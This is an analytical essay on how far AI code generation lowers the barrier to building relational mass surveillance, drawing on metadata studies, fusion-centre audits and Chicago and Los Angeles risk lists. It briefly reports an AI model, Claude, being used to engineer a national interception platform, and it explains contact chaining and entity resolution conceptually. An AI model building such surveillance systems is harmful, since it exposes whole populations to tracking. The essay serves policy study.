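# How much AI code generation lowers the skill barrier to building mass surveillance

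## What relational surveillance is and what it takes to build

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data about a whole population, or a large group, without suspicion of each person in it. Relational surveillance maps ties between people, such as who calls, meets or follows whom. A city that runs face recognition on every street camera practises mass surveillance but may never map these ties. A detective who charts the ties among known members of one gang is doing relational surveillance on a small scale. A state or company does both when it maps the relationships of most people in a country.

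Systems on that scale used to take a team of engineers. With AI code generation, models now write, fix and run software from instructions in ordinary language. It is still unclear how far this lowers the barrier, but according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one consultant in Mali used the company's AI model, Claude, to engineer an interception platform for the whole country.

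The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg (2008) developed the concept of relational surveillance in *Freedom of Association in a Networked World*, after newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency had gathered a huge database of domestic call records. She wrote about traffic data, now usually called metadata, which records the numbers, time and place of a communication but not its content. US law gave metadata its weakest protection, on the reasoning that a list of dialled numbers intrudes less than a recorded conversation. Strandburg thought this reasoning missed a separate harm, to freedom of association. Calling patterns can reveal a political group before it has a name or a list of members, and even before its members realise they have formed one. They also reveal people who only made an inquiry or subscribed to a mailing list.

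Armies have analysed communications traffic for a century. In 1941 British analysts reconstructed the structure of the German Air Force from its communications, which improved their estimate of its strength. But analysts of that era had to intercept signals as they were sent, and they worked with pen and paper. Strandburg attributes the change since then to fuller stored records, better network science and cheaper computing. She doesn't list programming labour, but she does describe how expense used to protect people. A police officer with a suspect's phone list would look into a contact's own contacts only if something about that contact justified the expense, which kept most innocent people out of the file. Cheap software weakens that protection by making it less expensive to look into each further set of contacts.

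Strandburg ranks the uses of network analysis from least to most intrusive. Analysts may study a network whose members they already know, to find out who matters in it. In targeted link analysis, they start with one suspect and follow that person's ties outward. In pattern analysis, they search a database for clusters that resemble, say, a terrorist cell, without starting from a suspect. She expected accuracy to fall as intrusion rose, and her case against pattern analysis still looks strong. Card companies can find fraud this way because they have many past cases to learn from and can phone the customer to clear up a mistake. Terrorist attacks are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and a covert cell's network may be structured much like that of an unpopular but lawful political group.

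### Why a map of ties reveals more than single records

*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that pattern-finding algorithms can recover sensitive facts from metadata, and that people use the term "metadata" loosely to cover a lot of information. Both points respond to advocates of mass surveillance, who often defend it by saying that metadata is less invasive than content.

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested the defence at Stanford. For *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), they collected the phone logs of more than 800 volunteers, covering about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred a probable diagnosis from the combination of these calls, though any one of them would mean little, as Stanford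 News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) recounts. The team also estimated that an analyst who starts from one phone and includes its contacts, and then their contacts, reaches roughly 25,000 people. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small and unrepresentative sample.

Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, measured how much other people's calls help to identify a person. They took the records of 43,606 phone subscribers, with pseudonyms in place of numbers, and trained a model to find a known person in them from that person's calling behaviour in a different week. Using only the person's direct contacts, the model picked the right person 15% of the time. Adding the contacts' own interactions raised this to 52%, and the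 model was still right 24% of the time after 20 weeks. Going one step further out in the network raised the 52% only to 57%. Replacing names with codes therefore protects people poorly as long as the data still shows the structure of their network.

People also cannot protect themselves by being careful, because other people's records can expose their communications. *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who obtains the records of a random fraction c of phone users. A tie between two people is visible if either of them is in that fraction, so the visible share of all ties is about 1 − (1 − c)², or 2% when c is 1%, whatever the network looks like. If the attacker can also obtain the records of those users' contacts, the exposure depends on the structure of the network. People with very many contacts increase it, and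 tight circles whose members mostly call each other reduce it. In four weeks of calls and texts among 1.4 million customers of a mobile operator, obtaining the records of 1% of users and their contacts exposed 46% of all communications. For an average person outside the 1%, including contacts' records raised the exposed share of their own communications from 1% to 36%.

### Five people and twelve calls

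A small invented case shows how records become a map. An analyst has a log of twelve calls:

| Between | Calls |
|---|---|
| Ana's contract phone and Ben | 3 |
| Ana's contract phone and Carla | 2 |
| Ben and Carla | 2 |
| An unregistered prepaid number and Dev | 3 |
| Dev and Elif | 2 |

Entity resolution means deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person. Suppose a call log contains six phone numbers in two groups that never call each other, and payment records show that Ana, whose number is in one group, tops up a prepaid number in the other. The analyst merges her two numbers and gets a single network of five people.

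Contact chaining starts from one person and collects their contacts, then the contacts' contacts, and each step is called a hop. From Elif, one hop reaches Dev, a second reaches Ana, and a third reaches Ben and Carla, which covers everybody in this example. The result is a list of people and their distances from Elif. Without the merge, the chain would have stopped at an anonymous prepaid number.

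A centrality score measures a person's position in the network. Strandburg describes two such scores. Degree is the number of people someone has ties with. Ana has three, Elif has one, and the others have two each. Betweenness measures how much other people's connections run through someone. The other four people form six pairs, and the shortest route between four of those pairs runs through Ana, so her score is four. Dev's score is three, and Ben, Carla and Elif each score zero.

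Ben and Dev each took part in five calls and each have two contacts, so their own phone records look alike. An analyst can tell them apart using other people's records, which show that Ben's two contacts also call each other and Dev's do not. Strandburg makes the same point about a suspect who talks to relatives, a congregation and a political group. The analyst cannot sort these contacts into groups from the suspect's own calls, and so wants the contacts' records as well, and then the records of the people they called.

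All of this depends on the merge being correct. If Ana pays for the prepaid phone but her brother uses it, the network splits back into two pieces and her betweenness drops from four to zero. She would have ranked as the most important person in the map only because of a clerical error. Strandburg warns that it is often unclear who uses a number, and nobody checks every merge by hand in a large system.

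Brian Uzzi, a sociologist at Northwestern University, told Science (2013) that the next step would be to use the frequency, duration and timing of calls to judge how close each pair of callers is, which breaks the network into smaller, overlapping circles. Sociologists worked out the basic network measures long ago, and free software computes them. Most of the difficulty in building a national system lies outside the mathematics.

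### Costs and gates

A working system needs seven inputs. Some take effort, and a builder can put in more or less of it. Others are strict requirements, and if even one is missing, the rest of the work is wasted.

| Input | What it covers | Effort or gate |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Call records, population registers, payments, locations | Gate |
| Legal authority or impunity | A law that permits collection, or no court able to stop it | Gate |
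| Software engineering | Code that takes in, merges, searches and displays the data | Effort for those who can program or pay; a gate for everyone else |
| Computing power | Storage and processors | Effort, mostly in the form of money |
| Analysts | People who judge leads and throw out errors | Effort |
| Upkeep | Repairs as data formats change and numbers pass to new users | Effort |
| Someone to act on the output | Police, border officers, an employer | Gate |

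Code is no use without data. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell ended their study by saying that, for work on whole populations, "the challenges are in sourcing the data, not computing on them" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). As academics, they had no power to demand anything from a phone company, but a ministry that licenses phone companies may already have access to the data. Some private buyers can also buy the data they want where brokers sell it.

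The least strict requirement is that someone act on the results. A relationship map that no officer uses leads to no arrests, but Strandburg argues that even the appearance of comprehensive relational surveillance deters people from joining unpopular groups. A government can therefore get that effect from a system that barely works.

Surveillance still requires other inputs when labour gets cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale, but that regimes still invest in advanced hardware, highly integrated datasets and biometric models. Analysts can also be a bottleneck. By the time Strandburg wrote, field offices of the FBI, the US federal police agency, were already complaining that they were swamped with meaningless leads, and faster software would have sent them more.

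Engineering is hard to classify in the table because a security service with a budget can pay for it like anything else, while for an official who can neither program nor hire a programmer, it blocks the project as completely as a lack of data would. Whether AI code generation only saves money or makes the project possible therefore depends on who is building.

### Uplift, and how much effort remains

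Researchers call the difference that AI makes "uplift". Anthropic uses the word for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. For a question about skill, a more useful, narrower definition is how much more a person achieves with AI than the same person would without it.

The baseline for "without it" is whatever the person would otherwise use, such as web search, open-source software, a hired programmer or a bought product. An intelligence service can go to a commercial surveillance vendor, so a model that writes its entire system may save it money without giving it any new ability. A clerk with a copy of a customer database and no budget has a much weaker baseline, so the same model may make a far larger difference.

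Where the builder could have done the work anyway, simple arithmetic limits the saving. Set the total effort of building and running the system at 1, and let s be engineering's share of it. If AI speeds up engineering by a factor of k and leaves everything else alone, the effort that remains is

(1 − s) + s/k

This is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law in computing, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole.

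| Engineering's share (s) | Twice as fast (k = 2) | Ten times as fast (k = 10) | Engineering costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 28% | 20% |

With a tenfold speed-up, effort falls to 73% of its old level if engineering was 30% of the work, and to 28% if it was 80%. The right-hand column shows the lowest level that faster coding alone can reach. At s = 0.3, even instant and perfect code leaves 70% of the work to do. Past a certain point, better coding models hardly reduce the effort further, and what remains depends almost entirely on s.

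The formula deliberately leaves out several factors. Models also read documents and sort leads, and where they take over analysts' work, the remaining effort is lower than these figures. On the other hand, a builder who saves effort may spend it on a bigger system. The formula also excludes gates, such as the need for phone companies' records. If the companies refuse to hand them over, 28% of the effort still produces nothing.

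### Three claims about the skill barrier

People who say that AI lowers the skill barrier may mean that experts now build faster, that a project needs fewer people, or that people who could not build before now can. These claims need different evidence and are easily confused. Anthropic's report has a section on cyberattacks titled "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which is a claim about new entrants, but the evidence in it is largely about headcount. A hacktivist, some profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that had recently required many skilled people, and the state operator is unlikely to have been a beginner.

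The claim that experts build faster with AI is the simplest to check. Researchers time programmers on the same kind of task with and without AI, and k is the ratio of the two times.

Making engineers ten times as fast isn't enough to reduce a team of ten to one, because the ten have different specialities. The remaining engineer would also need the model to supply the expertise of the other nine. If it can, the project costs less and involves fewer people who might refuse the work or leak it.

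The formula does not apply to new builders. Someone who would never have finished without AI has no finite baseline effort to divide, so k is undefined. Uplift for this group has to be measured by success rate. Suppose that 2 in 100 non-programmers can produce a working system using web search and open-source software, and 40 in 100 can do so with a model. The uplift is then 38 percentage points, regardless of how many hours they took. Most of those 40 would still have no population's records to put into the system. The exceptions are people who already hold the data, have the authority or impunity to use it, and lacked only engineers, such as those in a provincial police force or the security service of a poor state.

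## Fusion centres: what the audits found

A fusion centre is a US state or regional office where local, state and federal agencies pool and analyse intelligence. It already has police data, legal authority, officers who can act on a lead and a budget for software, so it avoids most of the obstacles that stop others from building surveillance systems. Audits of fusion centres show what goes wrong in an organisation that can buy its code.

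State and local police run fusion centres, often with staff and money from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to *Fusion Centers*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that wants federal funding to end. Lawfare traces the centres to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which federal agencies realised they had held the intelligence to prevent the attacks but failed to connect it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, counted 40 centres when it published its first report on them, 58 six months later, and at least 77 some years after that. The network later reached 80, and its purpose widened from terrorism to crime and other hazards.

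A report typically starts with a local police officer who notices something odd, such as a man photographing a dam, and writes it up. An analyst at the centre looks up the man's name and number plate in the databases that the member agencies share. If the matter seems to deserve national attention, a DHS officer posted at the centre drafts an intelligence report and sends it to headquarters. Reviewers there, including lawyers and privacy staff, publish it to other agencies or cancel it. People use software to find records and send reports, but they decide at every step whether the man matters.

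### The Senate investigation of 2012

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years investigating how well those people decided. Its staff read the 610 draft reports that the centres wrote from April 2009 to April 2010. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, or 31%. Many of the cancelled drafts contained nothing useful, and reviewers stopped 40 because the drafts might have violated the civil liberties or privacy of people named in them. One draft described a motorcycle club's leaflet advising members to be polite when police stopped them.

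Reviewers cancelled 31% of the drafts, but DHS kept copies for a year or more, possibly in breach of the Privacy Act, so people whom officers should never have written about stayed on file. Of the 386 unclassified reports DHS published from the period, the staff could connect only 94 to terrorism in any way. Government Executive (2012), which had an advance copy of the findings, noted that some of the reports repeated information that was already public.

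The subcommittee blamed poor training for much of this. DHS required about a week of training before sending an officer to report from a centre, and officers who kept filing useless or possibly illegal drafts faced no real consequences. The subcommittee also found that DHS could only estimate its spending on the centres since 2003 at somewhere between $289 million and $1.4 billion, and that San Diego's centre had bought 55 flat-screen televisions. Because the top estimate is almost five times the bottom one, nobody can work out what share of the cost was engineering, and that share limits how much money faster coding could save.

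DHS called the findings out of date, inaccurate and misleading, and said the subcommittee had refused to look at relevant intelligence. According to Dansky (2012), writing for the ACLU, the full Senate committee also denounced its subcommittee's report and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reported that DHS officials had pointed to a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee had examined that case and three other claimed successes, but could not confirm that the centres' contributions were as large as DHS claimed, or that they would not have been made without a fusion centre.

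The defenders are right that the sample covers what DHS officers sent to Washington and leaves out most of what the centres did for their own states' police. A centre could file worthless terrorism reports and still help a county solve burglaries. But it would then be an ordinary crime-analysis office, and Congress had paid for counterterrorism work.

### Later reviews

The criticisms changed little over the next decade. In 2013 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, studied 19 fusion centres, 16 police departments and 14 federal terrorism task forces. It described what it found as "organized chaos" because each locality collected information to its own standard and nobody checked the quality properly (Common Dreams, 2013). The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in 2014 that DHS had started to assess the centres' capabilities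 but still could not account accurately for the federal money they received. In 2017 three federal inspectors general reviewed the sharing of counterterrorism information and found that unpredictable funding led centres to focus on staying open instead of improving.

By 2022 the Brennan Center was mostly worried about whom fusion centres targeted. *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (German, Levinson-Waldman and Mueller-Hsia, 2022) describes centres that passed on federal warnings about "abortion-related violent extremists", a category that covered both sides of the abortion debate although only the anti-abortion side has a history of deadly violence. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told PBS that the centres collect so much information that it is hard to tell which threats are real. He called the network "entirely ineffective" before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. German has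 long campaigned to rein in the centres, but his complaint matches one that FBI field offices made about meaningless leads more than a decade earlier.

A recent case resembles the motorcycle leaflet. In July 2026 a fusion centre in Orange County, California, warned police that extremists might see city council meetings about Flock cameras, which read number plates, as a target. Many residents attend such meetings to oppose the cameras. The bulletin listed coordinated chanting and refusing to leave the podium among the possible safety risks, but also reported "no specific and credible threats". Better software would have delivered the same bulletin faster. 404 Media obtained the bulletin through a records request, and Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026) summarises it.

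Analysts sometimes get their targets from others. *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* (Patel, 2026) argues that a presidential order has turned the police cooperation built after 2001 against the administration's political opponents. If Patel is right, carrying out the order required no new system, because the offices and data already existed and agencies were already sharing information.

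### Who may search the data

California has unusually good evidence on the sharing of number-plate data, because a 2015 state law restricts who may receive the data and the software logs every search. The evidence concerns police departments, but fusion centres pool records from agencies of this kind. An audit in June 2026 found that federal agencies had improperly searched San Francisco's plate data (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*).

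*NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1* (November 2026), by the advocacy group Secure Justice, examined the logs of ten police agencies in northern California and found searches by federal or out-of-state agencies at nine of them. The tenth, Napa, had handed over only one month of logs. Federal and out-of-state agencies' share of outside searches ranged from 34.6% in Rohnert Park (665,365 of 1,924,949) to 0.0013% in Grass Valley, whose logs were incomplete.

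The totals are less alarming than they look. A police officer in Houston who searches the whole network for one car leaves an entry in the log of every agency whose data the search touches, so few of those 665,365 searches had anything to do with Rohnert Park. The sharing is still a legal problem, because California's attorney general told agencies in writing in 2023 that the law does not let them share plate data with other states or the federal government, and in 2025 sued the city of El Cajon for refusing to stop. The agencies' own logs contained the entries that showed the breach.

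### The developer and the warning banner

One failure did come from code, in the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN), which DHS uses to share sensitive but unclassified information with federal, state, local, foreign and private partners. A restricted part of the network, HSIN-Intel, is for vetted government intelligence staff. On 15 March 2023, while trying to fix a warning banner about permissions, a contract developer changed HSIN-Intel's permissions from a limited group to "everyone", so all HSIN users could read its library.

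The exposure lasted until 11 May. DHS's own inquiry counted 1,525 improper views of 439 intelligence products (attached to Wainstein, 2024, *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*). State and local users made 524 of the views, private-sector users 518, federal users 437 and non-US citizens 46. Twenty-nine products contained information on US persons, a term that includes companies and groups, and 13 of those named individuals. One reproduced a social media post with a police officer's home address and the phone numbers of the officer's relatives. The public learned of this only in September 2025, when WIRED reported on the memo, which the Brennan Center had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (Alger, 2025, *Sensitive Intel Exposed*).

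The harm was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Visitors could look at the products but not download them, and most of the government users could have applied for access. The inquiry traced the error to a developer who could program but didn't know HSIN, and who worked by trial and error. A coding model might have explained what the "everyone" setting did, if asked. It would also let many more people change systems they don't understand. Nobody noticed this developer's change for eight weeks, until a team checking how customers used the network found it.

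The people around the developer didn't catch the consequences either. DHS's privacy office rated the incident's impact as minimal to low, apparently without reading any of the exposed products. The inquiry also found 12 products that named US persons without the required privacy marking, because staff often believed that only details such as social security numbers counted as personal information. Wainstein, the under secretary in charge, ordered a message to staff explaining the difference.

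Hackers reached HSIN's servers in late May and early June 2026, and by early July DHS had not established how much they had seen, according to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026). teiss reports that they also targeted a SharePoint system that staff used to work together. *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that staff had noticed suspicious activity in May but twice ruled it a false positive. How the hackers got in is not public, so the breach isn't evidence either way about coding skill. It does show that one intrusion into a shared system can expose what many agencies have contributed.

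### What an officer could already do with Gotham

None of these audits describes a centre that lacked search software. In 2019 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published a user manual for Gotham, which Palantir sells to police and intelligence agencies. Motherboard got the manual through a public-records request, though people sometimes describe it as leaked. The reporter, Haskins, sent the request to a fusion centre that serves around 300 communities (Haskins, *Palantir, NCRIC (Northern California Regional Intelligence Center)*).

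Officers search Gotham by filling in a form, which takes almost no programming. Palantir's manual for police explains how to search with part of a name, phone number or number plate, using an asterisk or a question mark for the missing characters. Officers can also limit results to dates before or after a given day.

The results included much more than a criminal record. Schneier on Security's *Palantir's Surveillance Service for Law Enforcement* (2019) lists what an officer could find from a name, according to the manual: phone numbers, current and past addresses, bank accounts, and business and family relationships. An officer could also use a number plate to find where cameras had recorded the car. The software could map a suspect's relatives and business associates and, in theory, retrieve the same details about each of them. Strandburg calls this targeted link analysis. The manual doesn't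 show an officer mapping a whole population.

Gotham joined and displayed only records that were already "in the agency's database", so an officer whose department had no bank data couldn't get any from it. The manual is also not evidence of how often the results were right. In its sales material for police, Palantir promises an "intuitive" interface and results with fewer resources, but a sales claim is weak evidence of either.

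An officer with a Gotham account could already do a lot in 2019 without knowing how to program, because Palantir had written the software. An AI model that writes another search form would therefore add little.

### Which input failed

The table sets the main findings against the inputs that a working system needs.

| Finding | What failed | Would cheaper code have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 188 of 610 drafts cancelled, 2009–10 | Training and data quality | In part: a program can spot a copied news story |
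| Cancelled drafts kept on file | Oversight | Yes, once somebody ordered deletion |
| Federal spending unaccounted for | Oversight | No |
| Outside agencies searching Californian plates | Sharing agreements | Yes, once somebody enforced the law |
| HSIN-Intel opened to every user | Code, and knowledge of the system | Perhaps |
| Orange County bulletin | Analysts' judgement | No |

Only the HSIN-Intel exposure began with a programming mistake. In two other rows, a very simple program could have solved the problem, and any contractor could have written it in 2010. Automatic deletion dates are easy to program, but the centres had no manager who wanted them.

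The audits tend to understate how often a lack of programming skill held projects back. Auditors look for broken rules and wasted money and seldom read source code, so they are more likely to find failures of oversight. A project that was abandoned because nobody could write the software also leaves no reports to audit. Fusion centres are better funded than most of the world's police, so their record is good evidence that code was not the main constraint for well-funded American offices, but weak evidence about anyone else.

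AI code generation would have made some difference even for these offices. Member agencies keep their records in different formats, and joining two databases used to mean paying a vendor or waiting for one. An analyst with a coding model can now attempt it in an afternoon. The centre would then hold more connected data, but its analysts would still have only a week of training and its quality control would still be weak. More joins would produce more false merges, and more leads for reviewers who were already struggling with the old volume. I would expect faster coding to increase the number of reports from a centre like those in the Senate's sample before it improved their quality.

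### Procurement as a point of oversight

A public body that buys surveillance software usually leaves records: a budget line, a contract, sometimes a council vote, and later a manual and a log of searches. Techdirt's *Public Records Request Nets User's Manual For Palantir's Souped-Up Surveillance Software* criticises proprietary products for letting companies into policing without the openness people expect of government, but notes that the agencies that buy them must still answer records requests. Journalists learned what Palantir's Gotham did because a customer had the manual. Secure Justice could likewise grade seven Flock contracts because it had the documents to review, and it gave three of them an F.

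A sticker on the solar panel of a Flock camera in Santa Cruz names the northern California fusion centre and a federal anti-drug programme as the panel's owners, though the programme can't legally own anything. *Follow the Fiduciary* (van Pelt, 2026) reports that a resident asked both the city and the centre for the paperwork. A police lieutenant said in an email that the equipment was on loan, but neither body produced a loan agreement. EPIC charges that fusion centres give local police cheap surveillance technology that nobody supervises, and the Santa Cruz records are consistent with that charge.

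AI coding would widen the gap in oversight. If an analyst builds their own tool to match licence plate records with utility bills, there is no contract or purchase to prompt a legal review. The tool may not log searches unless the analyst thinks to add that feature. Public-records law would normally still cover the tool, but people have to know it exists before they can request it.

Offices could keep unapproved databases long before AI. Black Agenda Report recounts a lawsuit in which a Maine state trooper alleged that the state's fusion centre kept an unlawful database of gun owners and spied on racial justice protesters. Hackers then exposed documents from 251 police websites, including that centre's. Neither disclosure came from a purchasing record. When one analyst can build such a database alone, fewer colleagues can report it.

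Building in-house also has advantages. Secure Justice marked Flock's contracts down for giving the company perpetual licences to local data and the right to change the platform without a city's approval, and a tool that the office owns avoids both. Auditors could also read its code, which a vendor may refuse to show, but they would still need a reason to look. KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) describes an independent audit that found gaps in privacy, data retention and oversight at a publicly known police centre. To oversee unannounced tools, a city would have to require approval whenever staff link databases about people, even if they spend no money.

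## Lists of high-risk people in Chicago and Los Angeles

During the 2010s, police in Chicago and Los Angeles kept lists of the people they thought most likely to be involved in violent crime. Fusion centres could buy finished search software, but these two departments each designed a scoring method with an outside research team. Inspectors and evaluators later described both methods in enough detail to judge how hard they were to build.

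### From co-arrests to a list

Shootings in Chicago often spread among people who know each other. CityLab's *How to Uproot a 'Tree of Death'* (2017) recounts three that happened within days: someone shot a gang member in the foot, a drive-by wounded two members of a rival gang, and then a bullet hit the mother of someone in the first gang. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos studied how the risk of gun violence follows social ties. Police record whom they arrest together, and these records can stand in for a list of friendships because two people arrested together probably know each other.

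This research inspired Chicago's Strategic Subject List, according to The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017). Papachristos later distanced himself from the list, partly because police might use it to predict who would become a shooter.

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led by Miles Wernick, built the model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which had only two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of victims who had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. Suppose police arrested Luis with Marcus, who later became a homicide victim, and on another day arrested Omar with Luis. Luis has one first-degree link to a victim, and Omar has one second-degree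 link. This is contact chaining that uses arrests instead of phone calls and stops after two hops.

The model added up each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight and fitted a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For a few people with many links, the estimated odds of becoming a homicide victim were thousands of times those of the general public. The researchers didn't trust numbers that large, so they capped the score at "500+".

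Police staff then edited the results. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers plus everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters also used its own intelligence and left some high scorers off. The list that went out on 26 March 2013 had 426 names.

### What the list did in its first year

Saunders and her colleagues evaluated this pilot for RAND, a research organisation. The police wouldn't let them assign people to the list at random, but some people with high scores had been left off it, either because their district had too many high scorers or because staff had passed over them. To build a comparison group, the researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and network ties. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. The researchers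 followed both groups for a year.

Being on the list did not measurably change a person's chance of becoming a shooting or homicide victim, but police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting as someone in the matched group. That estimate is based on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and the paper's standard error implies a range from about 1.2 to 6.7. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

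Three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so the model missed more than 99% of them. Listed people were killed at 233 times the rate of the average resident, so the model did find people in unusual danger. Monthly homicides fell by about four after the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested release dates up to six months earlier, so the decline began before the list came out.

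Better predictions might not have helped much, because commanders had no specific instructions about what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with listed people, and listed people were about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded contact with an officer. John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, said the programme "just got lost" among other anti-crime efforts until police needed to find suspects, according to Fortune (2016).

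### The network disappears

The fifth version no longer used co-arrest counts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the variables that replaced them: age at latest arrest, number of times the person had been a victim of a shooting or an assault, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, a trend in recent crime, and gang affiliation. The sixth version also dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. The project had begun as relational surveillance but now scored people individually. The only training material for commanders dated from the third version and still described co-arrests as a factor.

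Upturn's *How Strategic Is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List* analysed the scores after the Chicago Sun-Times fought a legal battle for the data. Age alone explained about 89% of the variation. The New York Times found that a score fell by about 40 points per decade of age, and that nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. In WTTW News' *Chicago Police Use Algorithm to Predict, Combat Violence*, Deputy Chief Jonathan Lewin described the inputs as the kind of "common sense elements" that officers would come up with around a conference table.

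The simple score still had some predictive value at the very top. Over a third of the people who scored 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. This may be partly circular, because getting shot raised a person's score by around 20 points, though the Times judged the effect to be small. The score was less useful further down. The 1,400 highest scorers accounted for less than 20% of the city's gun violence that year, although the police chief had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of its violence.

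Police said they paid attention to anyone who scored 250 or more. Upturn counted 287,404 such people out of 398,684 in the data, or about 24 for every officer in the department. It also counted 127,524 people who had never been arrested or shot, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General says everyone with a score had been arrested at least once in the previous four years. The most likely explanation is that the released data covered only certain kinds of arrest, so someone arrested only for shoplifting would appear to have no record.

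### Why Chicago stopped

The department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the six versions. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable, mostly because they were out of date. They did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, although Upturn had written that the system recalculated them every day. Some records showed people committing crimes after their date of death. Others listed more weapons incidents for a four-year period than for the ten-year period that contained it.

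Officers also misunderstood the scores. In the department's own data, 16.3% of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed that 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. Every sworn officer could look up scores, whether or not their job required it. The county sheriff also had access under a signed agreement, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency did. Some scores also reached prosecutors and the mayor's office.

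Nobody evaluated versions two to five of Chicago's list. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police said they were already using the fifth, which made the results easy to dismiss.

The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. Its federal grant had run out and it had no plan to fund the work itself. The institute had calculated every score, and by August 2019 it had not given the department the algorithm. On 21 November, the police said they expected to receive it the following week.

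### Points in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used a simpler method. Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) combined patrols in high-crime places with a list of "chronic offenders". The police designed it with Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm, and its designers compared it to laser surgery, with offenders as the tumours. It started in 2011 in Newton, an area with more than 40 active gangs according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that funded the programme. By the time of the review, it had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas.

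An analyst read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people, chose someone to check, and added up points. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the rules:

| Reason for points | Original rule | Rule from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
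| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 if any on record | 5 per arrest in the last two years |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier handgun arrest | 5 per incident in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 highest scorers in each area went on that area's list. The weights could produce odd rankings. Under the 2017 rules, a gang member on probation with six police contacts and no violent or gun incidents got 16 points, one more than someone with three recent arrests for violence and nothing else. The written rules didn't define "violent crime", "gang member" or "quality contact". Police staff said a quality contact was one where the officer's notes mentioned a gun.

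Many areas did not follow even these rules. Of the eight areas the inspectors visited, five picked people on informal referrals from officers, and three of those five calculated the points afterwards to fill in the database. Two areas didn't use points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. The database had 637 people, 112 of whom had zero points. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no gun arrest.

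The main evidence that LASER worked comes from Newton, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. A 2013 study summarised in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* also linked the programme to significant falls in gun crime where police used both the list and extra patrols. But the firm that reported the Newton results had helped design LASER, and the list may have contributed little to the fall in homicides. Newton police gave the inspectors only four bulletins about listed people and said officers had never received them. The patrols are a likelier cause, but later records of them are also poor. In 2018, up to a third of the police time logged in LASER zones came from cars parked at police buildings inside the zones.

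The department stopped using the list in August 2018, after community groups had complained and while the inspectors were starting their review.

### Predicting places in Plainfield

Place-based prediction uses past crime reports to predict where crime is likely to happen next. It doesn't need records about individuals or map the ties between them. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. The success rate for burglary predictions was 0.1%.

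A patrol might prevent the crime that the software predicted, which would make a correct prediction look wrong. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excludes the locations that officers had visited, of which there were only 129. Plainfield's police, who had paid $20,500 for the first year of the software, said even those visits were coincidences because they had never used the predictions to direct patrols.

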